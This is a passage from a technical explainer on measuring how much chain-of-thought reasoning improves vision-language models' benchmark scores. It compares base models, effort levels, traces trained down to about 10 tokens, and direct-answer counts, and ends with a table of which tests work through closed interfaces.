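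The researchers also had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct point in each of 4,842 traces with the wrong ending. It classified most of the changes from right to wrong as misreadings of the image or faulty logic. Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark. The proportions varied by task and model. Visual errors accounted for 73.8% of the correct answers ThinkLite-VL abandoned on MathVision, another mathematics benchmark, while logical errors accounted for 70.9% of those R1-VL abandoned on MathVerse.

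### Comparing with the base model

The base model can usually answer directly, so it can be scored on direct answers without an unusual prefill. Jin and colleagues compared six reasoning-tuned models with their base models on the same 12 tasks they used to compare prompts. The five open models (VL-Rethinker and MM-Eureka, in two sizes each, and QVQ-72B-Preview) scored only slightly higher than their base models on average.

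Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking improved much more on most of the reasoning tasks, including by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. In one such puzzle, the model has to work out how long a grid of fresh and rotten kiwis takes to rot completely if the rot spreads to neighbouring fruit every minute. A trace can help by recording the grid after each minute. Yet a CoT prompt raised ordinary models' scores on these puzzles by only 0.2 points on average. Reasoning training may have made Gemini's traces far more useful than prompted ones, or Google may have improved the model in other ways at the same time.

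A comparison with the base model cannot separate those explanations, because the weights differ as well as the reasoning. The same problem applies when scores fall. Most of the reasoning-tuned models that Kancheti and colleagues tested scored below their base models on spatial questions, but the changed weights could explain this as much as the reasoning trace.

The base model may also reason in its replies. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) reports accuracy and reply length for the Thinking and Instruct releases of Qwen3-VL. Testers often use the Instruct release as a substitute for the Thinking release's base model, though it is not strictly that model. The table shows the 4B results.

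| Benchmark | Thinking (%) | Instruct (%) | Difference (points) | Average tokens, Thinking | Average tokens, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (mathematics) | 45.8 | 37.9 | +7.9 | 1,724 | 878 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 40.3 | 33.3 | +7.0 | 1,824 | 836 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 58.3 | 49.1 | +9.2 | 1,332 | 833 |
| MMBench (general) | 75.5 | 70.9 | +4.6 | 1,467 | 136 |
| TextVQA (reading text) | 77.5 | 76.3 | +1.2 | 501 | 52 |
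| OCRBench (reading text) | 81.3 | 84.8 | −3.5 | 477 | 45 |

The Instruct model's replies averaged more than 800 tokens on MMMU and on both mathematics benchmarks, so these rows mostly compare long reasoning with shorter reasoning. The gain over a direct answer could be larger. On the two text-reading benchmarks, the Instruct replies were short enough that the comparison is closer to one between reasoning and no reasoning.

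Huang and colleagues conclude that the Thinking models lose about 5% on those two benchmarks. Their results for three model sizes show a smaller and less consistent loss. The differences range from −4.5 to +1.2 points and average −2.1.

The test setup also affects scores. Bi and colleagues allowed replies of up to 32,768 tokens and measured 67.0% for the 4B Thinking model on MMMU, while Huang and colleagues measured 58.3% for the same model. This 8.7-point gap is almost as large as the 9.2-point difference between the Thinking and Instruct releases.

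Testers may not know which base model a closed model came from, so they may compare it with an older model from the same company instead. The two models may also differ in default reasoning effort, as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 did. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark in which models can ask questions about images, notes that GPT-5.5 reasons at medium effort by default, while GPT-5.4 does not reason by default.

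### Comparing effort levels

Testers can compare effort levels in most closed models, and the weights stay the same. The comparison gives only part of the CoT gain, however:

CoT gain = (score at high effort − score at low effort) + (score at low effort − score without reasoning)

If a model always reasons, a tester can measure how its score changes between effort levels, but not how it compares with the score the model would get without reasoning. The unmeasured difference can be the larger one. On the vision tasks described earlier, nearly all of Gemini 3.6 Flash's improvement came between no thinking and low effort.

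*CaveBench* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) compares effort levels on a physics benchmark. The model sees images from inside a simulated apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin containing balloons, balls and pendulums, and must work out which hidden controls acted on the apparatus from outside. An answer counts as correct only if it names the right controls at every step. When effort went from low to high, GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 59.5% to 74.0%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5% to 8.0%.

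Neither model has a setting that turns reasoning off, so the results can't show whether a little reasoning helps Sol. If it does, Sol's full CoT gain is more than 14.5 points. Gemini's loss doesn't show that reasoning makes it worse than answering directly, because its low-effort score could still be higher than its score without reasoning. Lin and colleagues also marked unreadable answers as wrong, so missing or badly formatted answers could explain part of Gemini's loss.

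The choice of effort levels can change the conclusion. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested GPT-6 Astra at medium effort and above. More effort generally raised overall scores, but on one group of questions Astra's score fell by 14 points between "high" and "xhigh", the next level up. Several models did best at a middle level on some kinds of question, so comparing only the lowest and highest levels could miss a benefit.

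When a model always reasons, an older model that can run without reasoning sometimes provides a baseline. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested GPT-5.5, which has a "none" setting, on 85 questions that require repeated looks at an image, such as following a rope through several crossings and listing the labels along it. People averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% without reasoning and 10.6% at its highest effort, which cost nearly 100 times as much. More effort did not help Claude Fable 5, which scored 3.5% at its maximum.

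GPT-5.5 went from two correct answers to nine, so it got between seven and nine questions right only with reasoning and at most two right only without it. By the paired formula given earlier, the 95% interval for the 8.2-point gain runs from 2.4 to 14.1 points at its narrowest and from 0.8 to 15.7 at its widest. Reasoning probably helped, but the test is too small to show by how much. Claude Fable 5's flat result is also hard to interpret, because it got almost every question wrong at every reasoning level and may be unable to see what it needs to answer them.

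Testing a model at several token budgets reveals more than testing it at two effort levels. On the video questions in *PerceptionComp* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash improved with each increase in its thinking budget, from 1,024 to 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini improved noticeably between low and moderate budgets on visual puzzles, but less at higher ones. If gains shrink as the budget grows, the first few hundred tokens may have helped most, but a model that always reasons can't be tested without them. Accuracy can also fall as soon as thinking is turned on, so using either set of results to estimate a score without reasoning would be a guess. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* could include a budget of zero because it tested hybrid models.

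The effort setting does not always change how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) compared the lengths of two models' reasoning traces on text tasks at different effort levels, and found that they hardly changed on arithmetic. The researchers suggest that the setting works mainly as an upper limit, and that training determines how much of it a model uses on each question. If so, a model could score the same at low and high effort simply because it reasoned the same amount both times. Other models respond strongly to the setting, as Gemini 4 Carbon did in *Humanity's First Exam*, so an effort comparison needs token counts as well as scores.

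### Training the trace away

Researchers with access to a model's weights can train it until it hardly reasons. Chen, Chen and colleagues did this with a model built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B in *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026). During training, the model writes several replies to each question. If most are correct, the method treats the question as easy and gives the shorter correct replies a larger reward.

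In a separate experiment, the model was trained for longer and the questions were not filtered during training. Easy questions came to dominate, and the reasoning traces shrank to a nearly fixed text of about 10 tokens.

| Task group | Usual trace (tokens) | Accuracy with usual trace (%) | Accuracy with about 10 tokens (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 207 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 2.6 |
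| Reasoning | 416 | 56.5 | 44.3 | 12.2 |

This method avoids the main weakness of a prefill, because the model was trained to give short replies. The large difference between the two losses also agrees with the forced-answer results on science diagrams and mathematics. But the extra training changed the weights, and so much training on easy questions may have made the model worse at hard ones in ways that a longer trace would not fix.

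The scores of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B make that possibility harder to dismiss. It averaged 63.6% on the same four perception benchmarks and 52.3% on the four reasoning benchmarks. The model with 10-token traces scored 5.0 points higher than the original on perception and 8.0 points lower on reasoning. The extra training may have hurt its reasoning, or the original model may have reasoned in its ordinary replies, as Qwen2.5-VL models often do. Some of the original model's scores come from earlier publications, so the setups may differ.

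Chen and colleagues had trained the model to mix written reasoning with special tokens that represent processed views of the image, such as an enlarged detail. These tokens made up about 32% of its output on perception tasks. Shortening the trace removed most of them too, so the 2.6-point loss is not due only to removing written steps.

### Counting questions that need no trace

Counting the questions a model can answer directly shows how often reasoning is unnecessary. Huang and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking could correctly answer 32.1% of 1,000 randomly sampled questions when asked for a direct answer. It could answer 36.7% without a reasoning stage by using its own description of the image. In one example, the image shows a cat and the question is what clothing material cats traditionally play with. The model only has to recognise the cat and recall that the answer is yarn.

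The CoT gain depends on both the 32.1% figure and the model's score on the same questions with its usual reasoning. If that score were 60%, the gain would be about 28 points, but if it were 40%, the gain would be about 8. The 32.1% also includes correct guesses. In the extreme case where every question had four options and the model guessed whenever it did not know the answer, it would have known only 9.5% of the answers, because 9.5% plus a quarter of the remaining 90.5% is about 32.1%.

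It is also unclear whether all the answers were direct. Huang and colleagues told the model in the prompt not to produce intermediate reasoning steps, but its usual chat template opens a reasoning trace after the prompt, as the previous section explained. Unless they changed the template, some of the "direct" answers probably followed a trace.

Huang and colleagues also measured how far they could shorten the model's correct replies. GPT-4o mini rewrote each one as briefly as it could while keeping the answer correct, and 35.4% of the replies were more than three times as long as the short version. This measures wordiness better than it measures the need for reasoning, because GPT-4o mini had the full reply when it wrote the short one. The original model might not have reached the answer without the steps that GPT-4o mini removed.

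Any such count depends on the questions in the sample. MM-Eureka's forced-answer scores, which are counts of the same kind, were 82.1% on science diagrams but 38.6% on mathematics.

### Which tests work on closed models

The table shows whether a tester can run each test through a company's online interface.

| Test | Possible through a closed interface? |
|---|---|
| Forcing an answer with no trace | Only if the company accepts a prefill and the model does not reason before continuing it |
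| Cutting the trace at each step | Rarely, because the tester needs the full trace and must be able to put part of it back |
| Comparing with the base model | Yes, if the company identifies the base model and still offers it |
| Comparing effort levels | Usually |
| Training the trace away | No, because it requires the weights |
| Counting questions that need no trace | Only if the usage records show no reasoning tokens for each question counted |

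Claude Fable 5.2 rejects prefills and has no setting that turns thinking off, so testers are mainly left with comparing effort levels. When a model's weights are published, a tester can run several of these tests on the same questions. It is useful to combine the forced answer with the base-model comparison because they have different weaknesses: an unfamiliar prefill can distort only the forced score, and the change of weights can affect only the base model's score. If the two direct-answer scores are similar, it is less likely that either problem had a large effect, provided that the base model's replies are short enough to count as direct.
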